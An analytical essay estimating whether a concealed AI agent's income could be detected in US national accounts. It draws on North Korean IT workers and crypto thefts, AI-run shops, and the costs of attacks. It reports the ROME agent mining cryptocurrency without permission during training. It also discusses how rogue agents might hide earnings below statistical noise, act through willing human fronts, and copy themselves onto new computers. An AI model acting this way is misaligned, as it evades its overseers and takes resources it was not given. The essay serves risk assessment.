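Undercounting AI investment would lower the discrepancy, whereas hiding income would raise it. Suppose an American company makes $10 billion of chips entirely from its own materials and sells them to a data centre operator, and both declare everything. The operator records the chips as an asset, so the purchase doesn't reduce its income before depreciation. GDI includes the chipmaker's $10 billion. If BEA leaves the chips out of investment, GDP misses that $10 billion, and the discrepancy falls by the same amount.

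A consultancy that hid $10 billion of sales to carmakers would raise the discrepancy by the same amount, and the two errors would cancel. If the operator instead rented cloud computing and deducted the bill as a running cost, its profit would be lower. GDP and GDI would both leave out the $10 billion, and the discrepancy wouldn't change.

Goldman's $115 billion might therefore have lowered the discrepancy by between zero and $115 billion, depending on how companies recorded their costs. The 2025 discrepancy was positive, at $230 billion, so other errors must have outweighed any such effect.

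### Free and cheaper services

Some writers think GDP misses far more than chips and cloud computing. *AI Dark Output*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, argues that much of what AI produces could become invisible in GDP because it is so cheap. In one of its examples, a firm replaces a $10,000 personnel service with $10 of AI use, and GDP falls by $9,990 although the same work gets done.

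That example is wrong if the firm keeps charging its own customers the same prices. The firm's profit rises by the $9,990 it saves and the AI company earns $10, which together offset the income the old supplier lost, so GDP is unchanged.

The argument works better for households. If an AI system writes a will for 50 cents instead of the $150 a lawyer charged, recorded spending on wills falls by $149.50. The family is better off because it can spend that money on something else. But nobody has secretly earned the $149.50, so there is no hidden income to find.

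Free services raise the same issue. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) note in *Making AI Count* that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. The accounts show no household purchase when people use the free version, however useful they find it. Economists could estimate its value from surveys or from the price of the paid version, but this would measure the benefit to users, not money that the AI system or its owner received.

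Falling prices can still cause an error in the accounts. If BEA's price indexes miss improvements in AI services, real output grows faster than the statistics show. Soto and colleagues warn of this problem in services, where statisticians often infer output from revenue. But as with the missing October 2025 prices, the error would affect GDP and GDI alike, so it would not reveal a hidden seller.

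SemiAnalysis also gives a figure of $1.5 trillion for the labour cost of tasks that current AI could plausibly help with or take over. This is not an estimate of missing output, and SemiAnalysis says most of its evidence so far points to AI helping workers rather than replacing them.

### Proposals for a separate AI account

Statisticians could reduce the uncertainty about the declared industry by creating a satellite account for AI. This is a set of extra tables that use the same data and methods as GDP but bring together an activity spread over many industries. BEA already has one for the digital economy, which made up 10 percent of GDP in 2022.

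*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2026), a paper by three BEA employees, describes how the agency could build such an account. BEA would choose the relevant products from its tables of what each industry makes and buys, separate the AI share of each product, and then calculate the output and jobs that share accounts for. Separating the AI share is the hardest step because the tables, though detailed enough to distinguish three kinds of circular saw blade for woodworking, have no category that contains only AI. BEA would need outside data, such as chipmakers' financial reports, and new government surveys would take many years. The agency would also have to decide whether building a data centre counts as producing AI.

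Korinek and McKelvey argue that governments should start changing their statistics now because such changes are slow. It took decades from the first proposal for research to be counted as investment. They are particularly concerned about taxes, because if AI replaces workers, governments will collect less from wages, and a finance ministry that wants to tax AI instead must know how large the industry is. They don't claim that errors in measuring AI already change headline GDP much, but they expect the problem to grow because AI might replace human labour, whereas computer chips and the internet mostly made people more productive.

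The 2025 edition of the international rules for national accounts lists AI as a separate type of software, according to Coyle and Poquiz. In June 2026, BEA's director promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year (Arora 2026).

A satellite account would still leave out a hidden AI business whose human front declared its sales as ordinary consulting or did not declare them.

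### Finding a concealed tenth

Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of computing includes what a concealed AI system uses, because a data centre uses electricity whether or not its customers report their income. To find hidden activity, an analyst could compare this estimate with the revenue that AI companies report and look for computing that nobody seems to have paid for.

Korinek and McKelvey put AI services at $164 billion in 2025, while Morningstar puts US revenue from them at perhaps $100 billion. Free use probably explains part of the $64 billion difference, because it requires computing but brings in no revenue. Different definitions may explain some of the rest.

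The method would also greatly underestimate a hidden business that earned a lot from little computing. A consultancy that rented $2 billion of computing and sold $12 billion of advice would add only $3 billion to the estimate of AI services, because the method multiplies the $2 billion by 1.5.

If concealed AI activity were a tenth as large as the declared industry, it would amount to $25 billion. Even if all of it appeared in the gap between GDP and GDI, the chance of an alarm would rise only from 5 percent to about 6 percent. Concealed activity of that proportion would reach the $557 billion threshold only if the declared industry produced almost $5.6 trillion a year, or 18 percent of GDP. As long as economists cannot tell whether AI companies openly sold $100 billion or $164 billion of services, they cannot use the same totals to find an undeclared $25 billion.

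## North Korea's concealed earnings abroad

The closest human parallel to a hidden AI business is probably North Korea's remote workforce. North Korean programmers work for foreign companies under false names, and North Korean hackers steal cryptocurrency. Both groups work through computers and need other people to open accounts or turn the money into cash. They have brought in billions of dollars for their government, but never close to $25 billion in one year.

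### Programmers under false names

Until 2024, a United Nations panel monitored how North Korea evaded sanctions. After a Russian veto ended the panel, 11 countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the work, as Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026) explains. The members include the United States, Japan and South Korea.

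MSMT's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), which covers January 2024 to September 2025, reports that North Korea (the DPRK) sent IT workers to at least eight countries. The overwhelming majority, between 1,000 and 1,500 people, were in China. Helpers in the United States, Japan, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates found them jobs and passed on their pay.

At an assumed wage of $100,000 a year each, 1,500 workers would earn roughly $150 million in total, or about 0.03 percent of the $557 billion threshold for the gap between GDP and GDI. Each worker would have to earn about $370 million a year to reach the threshold. Other teams work from North Korea itself and would add to the total, but not enough to reach the threshold.

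The wages would be hard to find in the accounts even if they were much larger. Suppose a programmer in China gets a job at an American carmaker by pretending to be American. The carmaker pays a $100,000 salary to a helper in the United States, who keeps $10,000 and sends the rest to China. The programmer does the work in China, so $90,000 should count as an imported service. But the carmaker's payroll lists an ordinary American employee, so BEA subtracts no import from GDP and includes the full salary in GDI. Both totals are $90,000 too high, and the gap between them doesn't change.

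If the carmaker had knowingly hired a foreign freelancer, it would have reported an import. GDP and GDI would both be correct, even if the freelancer's name and nationality were false. In the first case, the only trace would be the transfer to China. If BEA's data included the transfer, US net errors and omissions would fall by $90,000, because no import would be recorded to match it.

An AI system that took the same job and ran on American servers would leave even less of a trace, because its work would belong in US GDP and the accounts would correctly include the whole salary.

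### Yearly totals for stolen cryptocurrency

The thefts bring in much more than these assumed wages. MSMT counted at least $1.19 billion in 2024 and $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the 2025 total at $2.02 billion by early December, according to Dawn's *North Korea leads global crypto hacks with $2bn in 2025* (2025). Most of that came from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai. Hackers took about $1.5 billion from it in February 2025, and the FBI blamed North Korea within days, according to Reuters' *FBI says North Korea was responsible for $1.5 billion ByBit hack* (2025).

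A larger theft followed on 29 October 2026, when hackers took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest exchange. The next day TRM Labs, a competitor of Chainalysis, published *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, which puts North Korea's total for 2026 at $7.4 billion.

The table compares these sums with US GDP in 2025 and with the one-year threshold. The percentages are calculations, not published estimates.

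| Period | Stolen | Share of US GDP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bybit theft, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 2025, to early December | $2.02 billion | 0.007% | 0.4% |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | 0.024% | 1.3% |

The 2026 total would have to be 75 times larger to reach the threshold. If all $7.4 billion had entered the gap between GDP and GDI, the chance of an alarm would have risen from 5 percent to 5.3 percent.

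The thefts should not affect the gap, because a theft only transfers existing assets. Neither exchange is American, so most of the losses probably also fall outside the US accounts. A theft from an American exchange could still cause a small error. If the exchange deducted a stolen $1.5 billion from its taxable profit and BEA failed to reverse the deduction, GDI would be $1.5 billion too low.

### How reliable the totals are

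Researchers reach these totals by listing known thefts, deciding which ones North Korea carried out and adding up what the assets were worth when they were stolen. MSMT worked with Chainalysis and the security firm Mandiant, and included only thefts that it could attribute with high certainty, so its totals are minimums. CoinGeek's *North Korean hackers stole two-thirds of crypto in 2026* (2026) gives Chainalysis' own figure for 2024 as $1.34 billion, about 13 percent more than MSMT's.

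The totals for longer periods differ more. TRM Labs counts $12.8 billion since 2017, which leaves $5.4 billion for 2017 through 2025. Chainalysis' total through 2025 is $6.75 billion, a quarter higher. The two companies may start counting from different years or disagree about which thefts were North Korean.

Official statements can introduce further errors. In January 2026, Australia's ambassador to the United Nations cited the monitoring team's report for a 2024 total of "at least 1.9 billion dollars" (Larsen, 2026, *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) Second Report Launch Event*). The report gives $1.19 billion, so the speech probably dropped a digit.

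A few large thefts also make up most of every total. Three thefts accounted for 70 percent of the 2024 figure, and the Bybit theft alone accounted for 89 percent of the figure for the first nine months of 2025. In July 2026, TRM Labs reported that North Korea's thefts had fallen to $643 million in the first half of the year, from about $1.7 billion in the first half of 2025. The Binance theft, which took most of the money in about 20 minutes, then made 2026 the worst year on record. An average of past years is therefore a poor predictor of the next year's total.

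The totals also overstate what North Korea can spend. Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) describes how the thieves exchanged $325 million of tokens for others worth $285 million, losing 12 percent in about 20 minutes. Companies and authorities froze $2.7 billion of the Binance money. Subtracting just the frozen assets from the 2026 total leaves about $4.7 billion.

On the other hand, TRM Labs warned in July that its figures cover only hacks, not scams or the wages of IT workers. The US Justice Department has since described a separate North Korean scheme that took about $400 million over 18 months by tricking people into installing harmful software, according to TechRadar's *FBI seizes tools used by North Korean hackers*. The $7.4 billion may exclude some or all of that money.

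North Korea may also have committed thefts that nobody has linked to it. PC Gamer's *North Korea's crypto thieving went into overdrive in 2025* (2026) reports that Chainalysis found 74 percent fewer known North Korean attacks in 2025 than in 2024, and suggested that researchers might be seeing "only the most visible portion" of the activity. But an undiscovered theft as large as the $1.5 billion one from Bybit is unlikely, because an exchange would notice the loss.

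### How investigators traced the thefts

Most cryptocurrencies run on a blockchain, a public record of every transfer. The record lists senders and recipients by their addresses, strings of letters and numbers. Anyone can therefore watch stolen money move, but can't tell from the record alone who controls it.

According to Chainalysis, money began leaving Binance at about 4:20 p.m. Eastern time. The first freezes came at 5:14 p.m. By the next morning, Chainalysis had attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, the North Korean group that the FBI blamed for the Bybit theft. The FBI confirmed the attribution on 31 October and listed 628 addresses for other companies to block (Help Net Security, *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea*, 2026).

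To identify the person or group behind an address, investigators look for connections with earlier cases. MSMT gives the example of a Chinese trader whose address received money linked to three separate hacks between 2021 and 2024. Investigators who identify the owner of such an address have a lead in every case connected to it.

This method would work less well against an AI system's first theft, because investigators would have no earlier thefts to compare it with. They could still trace the money, and they might find a human helper when somebody tried to exchange it for cash. But as with ownership records, that would not show that an AI system was in control.

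North Korea denies the Binance theft. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, called the accusation "a grave political provocation", according to Protos' *US seizes $1.2 billion frozen after North Korean Binance hack*. The case against North Korea is still strong, because Chainalysis and TRM Labs both attributed the theft to it within a day and the FBI then agreed. Investigators also traced the break-in to a Binance employee who had received malware during a fake job interview, a method that resembles TraderTraitor's earlier work. But the two companies studied the same public record and both sell tracing services, so their findings are not fully independent. Outsiders also can't check any evidence the FBI has kept private.

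The FBI named North Korea as the Bybit thief in February 2025, but according to MSMT, the thieves had still converted all the money into ordinary currency by that September.

More of the Binance money may be recoverable, because much of it was in stablecoins. A company issues these tokens, promises to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar, and can often freeze them. By mid-November, US courts had authorized the Justice Department to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen $2.7 billion. But by early December, Binance had recovered only $27.8 million, less than half a percent of its loss, according to Jeong, in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. At the end of October, the thieves still held $2.4 billion in assets that no issuer could freeze.

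### How employers can find the workers

An employer who gets working software for a salary has no obvious reason to complain, unlike a theft victim, who knows that money is missing. Investigators therefore rely more on documents and payments to find the IT workers. MSMT used information from governments and companies such as Upwork, a website where businesses hire freelancers, to name individual workers, the front companies that employed them and some of the accounts that received their pay.

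The monitoring team recommends that employers verify remote workers' identity documents, check that bank details match them, and question any request to pay an account in another name. It also advises against paying wages in cryptocurrency. An employer can make these checks on a single salary, which is millions of times smaller than the smallest sum that would show in the national accounts.

These checks look for a false identity, so they would be less useful against an AI system that worked through a willing person. That person could apply in their own name, show a real passport, attend the interview and receive the salary in their own bank account. The employer might become suspicious only if the quality or speed of the work did not fit that person.

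Some IT workers attract attention by stealing as well as working. The monitoring team attributes nine of the 2024 thefts to IT workers, totaling about $23 million, or 2 percent of the year's total. A worker who only collected a salary would give investigators less to look for.

Prosecutors and sanctions officials have also exposed parts of the network. The US Treasury named IT front companies in China and Russia as early as 2018, and in July 2024 the Justice Department charged a North Korean hacker over attacks on American hospitals. These cases can reveal details that companies could not find on their own, but they often come years after the work began.

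### What the money paid for

American and Australian officials say that North Korea spends the money on nuclear weapons and missiles. The best evidence for this is which parts of the government run the operations. TraderTraitor belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, which is under UN sanctions. That connection alone does not show what the agency buys.

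The IT workers are more directly linked to weapons. According to MSMT, a body that develops missiles and probably nuclear weapons sends IT workers to Laos. Another weapons department's front company had IT workers in China and bought materials there for weapons programmes, including drone parts. North Korean officials have also used a stablecoin in deals for military equipment and for copper, which munitions factories need.

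Much of this evidence comes from governments that do not publish their sources, and the monitoring team consists of the United States and ten countries friendly to it. But the report names companies, people and accounts, so other governments can investigate them. The team says its members gave China much of the information about Chinese helpers in 2024. China did not indicate that it had acted on the team's information about several cryptocurrency traders.

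MSMT estimates that stolen cryptocurrency made up about one-third of North Korea's foreign currency revenue in 2024, which implies total revenue of about $3.6 billion. The true share was probably lower, because the estimate doesn't subtract what the thieves lost when they converted the cryptocurrency. Thefts made up a larger share in 2023, before North Korea began earning more from weapons sales to Russia.

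PC Gamer cites a UN estimate that such activity equals 13 percent of North Korea's GDP. If this refers to the $2.02 billion stolen in 2025, it implies a GDP of about $15.5 billion, and the 2026 thefts would equal almost half of that. The estimate is second-hand and theft is not part of GDP, so the comparison shows only how much larger the sums are relative to North Korea's economy than to that of the United States.

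A third of foreign currency revenue is also different from a third of weapons spending. Suppose the government earned $3.6 billion abroad, including $1.2 billion from theft, and spent $1 billion on imported weapons parts. Either the stolen money or the other $2.4 billion could have paid for all the parts, so the effect of the thefts depends on what the government would have cut without them. If it had cut all its imports by the same proportion, it would have bought a third fewer weapons parts. If it had cut only fuel or food, the thefts would have made no difference to the number of weapons. North Korea gives its weapons programmes high priority, so the effect may be smaller than one-third, even if officials are right that stolen money paid for some of the parts.

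## Money that AI agents have earned or taken so far

AI agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The money they are publicly known to have earned or taken is tiny compared with North Korea's thefts. Companies have let agents run a few small shops, mostly at a loss. In the best-documented unauthorised case, an agent used its developers' computers to mine cryptocurrency, but the developers did not publish how much it mined.

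### Shops that AI agents run with permission

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a small shop in its San Francisco lunchroom with the startup Andon Labs. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the products and set the prices, and people stocked the shelves. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. Anthropic wrote in its review of that phase, *Project Vend*, that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

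Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went better. Claudius ran on newer models, could see what it had paid for each item, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, but that agent approved Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

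The sums were still small. In one message, the chief executive agent reported revenue of $2,649.20 for the quarter, against a target of $15,000. It gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, but the gap was $12,350.80. Claudius couldn't make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase.

Andon Labs' seven AI-run vending machines had total sales of just over $14,000 by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). That is about $2,000 per machine before costs. Some of these machines may be Anthropic's, so the two companies' figures could overlap.

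In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger budgets. An agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, received $100,000 and a corporate card to open a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease on the space at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

Reports differ on how much Luna has lost. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a local reporter who found $60,000 left after about five months, with revenue far below the cost of running the AI model. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relies on The New York Times, says the shop was down $62,000 after four months. The figures would be consistent if $62,000 were the amount left rather than lost, but they might also count different costs.

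A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model, has done no better. It opened in mid-April 2026 with a budget of $21,000. By 12 May it had sold $5,700 of food and drink and used up more than $16,000 of the budget, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Some of that went on set-up costs, but Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that weren't in any dish on the menu.

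*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that on many of those days the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in. In its first month, the café had sold more than $200 a day. Ten sales would have to average over $20 each to match that, so daily revenue had probably fallen.

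These shops are weak evidence of the most an AI agent could earn. Andon Labs says it opened the San Francisco shop to study what agents can do, not to make money. An agent free to choose its own business would probably avoid rent and perishable food. But the shops also had help that a hidden agent might not have, including a San Francisco clerk who told a reporter, "It's almost like I'm running the store".

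### What an agent must earn to pay its own costs

Online work has lower fixed costs than a shop, but the agent still has to pay for computing. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding if, over a chosen period,

expected revenue ≥ model use + outside tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

They found little evidence that any agent can meet this condition for long. In one of their examples, an agent reportedly published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or less than 10 cents per post. They don't give its costs, so it is unclear whether it made a profit.

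They also mention a newer model whose developer reports running costs of about $1 an hour under certain configurations. If the blogging agent had run day and night at that price, the week's 168 hours would have cost $168 and left $32 for everything else. At $2 an hour, it would have lost $136. (This combines figures from two different systems, and the other calculations in this section are not published estimates either.)

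Better-paid work is harder for agents. In 2025, a leading agent delivered acceptable work on only 2.5 percent of projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance work. Later models may do better. Qu and colleagues also point out that hardly any tests measure an agent's revenue and costs together, so an agent that completes a job successfully may still lose money on it.

Even a million AI agents that only covered their costs would not change the gap between GDP and GDI. Suppose an agent sells $200 of advice to a carmaker, declares nothing, and spends the whole $200 on computing from a company that reports the sale. The carmaker deducts the cost of the advice, so its profit is $200 lower, but the computing company's income is $200 higher. The agent's value added is zero, so no income is missing from GDI.

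### Cryptocurrency mining during training

A team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba found an agent mining cryptocurrency without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how the team trained ROME, an agent that writes and runs software, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall first flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the team compared their times with its records of what the agent had done. The alerts coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, though none of its tasks had called for mining.

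According to the team, the mining took computing power away from training and raised costs. The paper's account of the incident does not include the cost, the value of any cryptocurrency, how long the mining lasted, or how much time passed between the first alert and the explanation.

The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the team revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the story to a wider audience in March. Outsiders depend on the team's own account, though the team has little obvious reason to invent a security failure of its own.

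Axios described the agent as having gone rogue. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejects that description and calls the mining a side effect of training. The paper supports the more cautious reading, because it doesn't show that ROME wanted money or planned how to spend it. In either case, ROME used the computing power without permission.

If the agent had taken control of 1,000 chips for a full week, and each chip rented for $2 an hour, the computing would have been worth $336,000. These figures are invented, and the real amount could be much smaller or larger. The one-year detection threshold of $557 billion is about 1.7 million times that amount. The national accounts would also record the chips' rental as an ordinary training cost, even though the developers would have received less training for their money.

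### How well models do on the separate steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some of the skills an agent would need to support itself, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60 percent of the time.

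The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They were weaker at the later steps of copying themselves onto new computers and continuing to run there. AISI simplified the tasks and considers models unlikely to succeed under real conditions, where an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing.

An agent with a 60 percent chance of success at each step would complete a four-step sequence about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴), if it had one attempt at each step and the outcomes were independent. Retrying would raise that figure, unless a failed attempt alerted somebody.

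At the Stockholm café, Mona also handled separate tasks better than the business as a whole. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. But it ordered too much bread on some days and failed to order it in time on others. An Andon Labs employee said this happened because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Mona lost track of earlier orders when they no longer fit.

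AISI's results are from 2025, so they probably understate what late-2026 models can do. AISI also warns that its tests may miss some of a model's ability. But an agent that can open an account and buy computing power doesn't necessarily have anything profitable to sell.

Agents may also be getting more direct access to money. AISI examined over 1,000 public software interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new ones let an agent make transfers or trades instead of only reading data. AISI did not check whether the interfaces worked as advertised, and its count does not measure how much money agents moved through them.

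### Observed sums and the detection threshold

The table compares the published sums with the $557 billion threshold. These sums are sales, not profits, and cover different periods. The last row shows a hypothetical case in which a million agents each match the blogging agent's revenue every week for a year.

| Case | Sum | How many times larger the threshold is |
|---|---|---|
| Blogging agent, one week | $200 | 2.8 billion |
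| Anthropic's shop, part of one quarter | $2,649 | 210 million |
| Stockholm café, first month | $5,700 | 98 million |
| Andon Labs' seven vending machines, to August 2025 | $14,000 | 40 million |
| ROME's mining | Not published | |
| One million blogging agents, one year | $10.4 billion | 54 |

Even the last row overstates what would show up in the gap between GDP and GDI. At $1 an hour each, the million agents would spend $8.7 billion a year on computing, leaving value added of about $1.7 billion. Reaching the threshold would take about 335 million agents. They would need $2.9 trillion of computing a year, almost 12 times the declared AI industry's entire output in 2025, so computing companies would run out of capacity long before the gap became noticeable.

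More profitable agents would need less computing to reach the threshold. The hypothetical consultancy that rents $2 billion of computing to produce $10 billion of value added would have to grow 56-fold. It would then need about $111 billion of computing, roughly half of what all American AI data centres supplied in 2025. That is conceivable, but suppliers would find it hard to overlook an undeclared customer of that size unless it bought through many front companies.

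Much smaller sums could still keep many agents running. At $1 an hour, $10 million a year pays for about 1,140 agents working around the clock. The $150 million that 1,500 North Korean remote workers might earn in a year would pay for about 17,000. Both estimates assume one developer's price, and an agent that runs at that price may not be capable enough to earn back what it costs.

### Trivial sums, or only the ones people found?

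These cases may suggest that AI agents do not yet earn enough to matter. Even with money, premises and human help from companies, most of the agents' shops lost money. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concludes that no AI system yet acts economically on its own behalf, because people still control all of them. ROME's mining doesn't disprove this, since its developers could investigate it and retrain the agent. It does show that an agent under human control can take resources its developers did not intend it to have.

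Alternatively, the known cases may be a poor sample. Andon Labs and Anthropic ran their shops to publish the results, whereas someone with a profitable trading agent has good reason to keep quiet about it and can declare the income as their own. The ROME team's firewall raised the alarm, and the team kept detailed records and published what it found. A company with weaker monitoring might never notice similar mining, and one that did might not tell anyone.

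The second reading is right about the sample, but a very large number of cases would have to be missing for the total to show in national statistics. Suppose only one unauthorised case in 1,000 becomes public, and each case is worth the invented $336,000. Those 1,000 cases would total $336 million, or 0.06 percent of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.7 million such cases in one year. A few very large cases could also reach it, but the owners of the money or computers would then probably notice their losses.

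The known cases may also become less representative as more people use agents to run businesses. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for Pion, a system that lets customers hand a company over to agents that have access to its email, phone and bank account. Andon Labs' researchers review Luna's messages to its staff, but a customer who only wants the income may not watch an agent as closely.

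## What dangerous actions cost, compared with the noise

An AI system that could do serious harm for $1 million would not need an income large enough to show in the US national accounts. The costs of past attacks, cyber operations and AI projects give a rough idea of what sums too small to show there can buy.

Terrorist attacks are the cheapest of these actions. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* puts the cost of the September 2001 attacks at $400,000 to $500,000, and of the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa at about $10,000. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, spent tens of millions of dollars on its weapons programme, according to Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018).

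*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses budgets of up to $10 million for a standard cyber operation by a leading state and up to $1 billion for a top-priority one.

AI development costs more. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. They also assume that an AI chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those prices, running 10,000 AI agents on one chip each for a full year (8,760 hours) would cost $131 million to $263 million.

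The largest single purchase is a data centre. One with a gigawatt of power capacity costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI spending.

The table divides the noise in the gap between GDP and GDI, a standard deviation of about $224 billion, by the cost of each dangerous action. It assumes a cost of $30 million for Aum Shinrikyo. The ratios and the other calculations in this section are not published estimates.

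| What the money paid for | Total cost | How many times larger the noise is |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy bombings, 1998 | $10,000 | 22 million |
| September 2001 attacks | $400,000–500,000 | 450,000–560,000 |
| Standard state cyber operation | up to $10 million | 22,400 |
| Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme | about $30 million | 7,500 |
| Computing for 10,000 AI agents, one year | $131–263 million | 850–1,700 |
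| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $500 million | 450 |
| Top-priority state cyber operation | up to $1 billion | 220 |
| OpenAI's research computing, 2024 | $5 billion | 45 |
| One-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | 6 |

The actions that cost up to $5 billion are far below the $557 billion threshold. Hiding $5 billion of income in one year would raise the chance of an alarm from 5 percent to 5.2 percent. The data centre comes closest to the threshold, but hiding the $38 billion needed to buy one in a single year would raise the chance to only 7 percent. An AI system would have to buy about 15 data centres in a year to reach the threshold. Only the spending of a whole industry exceeds it, such as the roughly $600 billion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI in 2026.

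Several of these costs are very rough. Adjusting the oldest ones for inflation would about double them, and the RAND budgets leave out the infrastructure and access a state has already built up before an operation. Estimates for Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, range from $100 million in International Business Times' *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog* to over $1 billion in a Dutch news report, a figure that Graham Cluley's *Stuxnet* finds hard to take seriously without an explanation. These uncertainties don't matter much for the comparison, since even $1 billion is less than half a percent of the noise.

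Training costs are also rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates to July 2026, which put the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. If the cost kept growing tenfold about every three years, a single run would not reach the threshold until the mid-2030s.

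### Is skill or money the limit?

The table supports the view that small sums are enough for dangerous actions. No test of national statistics could have detected the roughly $300,000 that passed through the September 2001 hijackers' US bank accounts over nearly two years. The 9/11 Commission describes ordinary wire transfers, deposits and cash withdrawals.

A shortage of skill might limit such harms even if money does not. Smeets, in *How Much Does a Cyber Weapon Cost?*, quotes a military commander who said that the main problem in running effective cyber operations was "people, people, people". Skilled programmers are expensive, and governments struggle to keep them because private companies pay more. An AI system that could do the programmers' work would remove much of this constraint.

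Using AI agents instead of people could save a lot of money. RAND's standard state operation involves about 100 people for a year and a budget of up to $10 million, or up to $100,000 per person. An agent that uses one chip around the clock costs $13,000 to $26,000 a year, so 100 agents would cost $1.3 million to $2.6 million. One developer reports a running cost of about $1 an hour, which would bring the total below $900,000. Each agent would also work more than four times as many hours as a full-time worker.

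But the comparison assumes that an agent can replace a hacker with years of experience. It also leaves out state advantages that RAND lists and skill cannot supply, such as legal protection and the ability to intercept communications. An AI system with $1 million and no government backing would be closer to RAND's category for criminal hacking groups, which covers about ten professionals working for several months.

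Some attacks need little money or skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts to rate ways of stealing an AI company's technical knowledge. The experts considered several feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, mainly because companies and their staff make mistakes. Smeets gives the example of the Shamoon virus, which wiped 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, although its code contained at least four significant errors.

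Attackers lower their costs by learning from earlier work and reusing tools, but better defences raise costs by forcing them to develop more complex tools. For this reason, Smeets does not conclude that cyber weapons are now cheap. A cyber weapon can also stop working overnight if the target fixes the flaw it relies on, so an attacker who wants a lasting capability has to keep developing new weapons and needs a steady income to pay for them. RAND says the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 standard operations a year, which at $10 million each would cost about $1 billion.

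The price of a given AI capability has fallen much more clearly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that costs $500 million to train today would cost about $8 million in four years, even if computing got no cheaper. The noise would not shrink, and it would grow with the economy if it stayed the same share of GDP. A sum too small to be dangerous now could therefore become dangerous without becoming any easier to detect.

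### The employee and the trillion-dollar fund

A group can carry out an attack with $500,000, but it may need much more to stay in control afterwards, because it would have to withstand governments and companies with far more money.

Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, illustrate this with an employee who goes rogue from a trillion-dollar hedge fund. The employee has $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's wealth. They calculate that even if unethical methods gave the employee "a 2x higher yearly growth rate", the employee would need 13 years to catch up.

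This is right only if the employee's fortune doubles every year relative to the fund's, because 13.3 doublings multiply a sum by 10,000. If the fund grew by 5 percent a year, the employee's money would have to grow by 110 percent a year (1.05 × 2 = 2.10).

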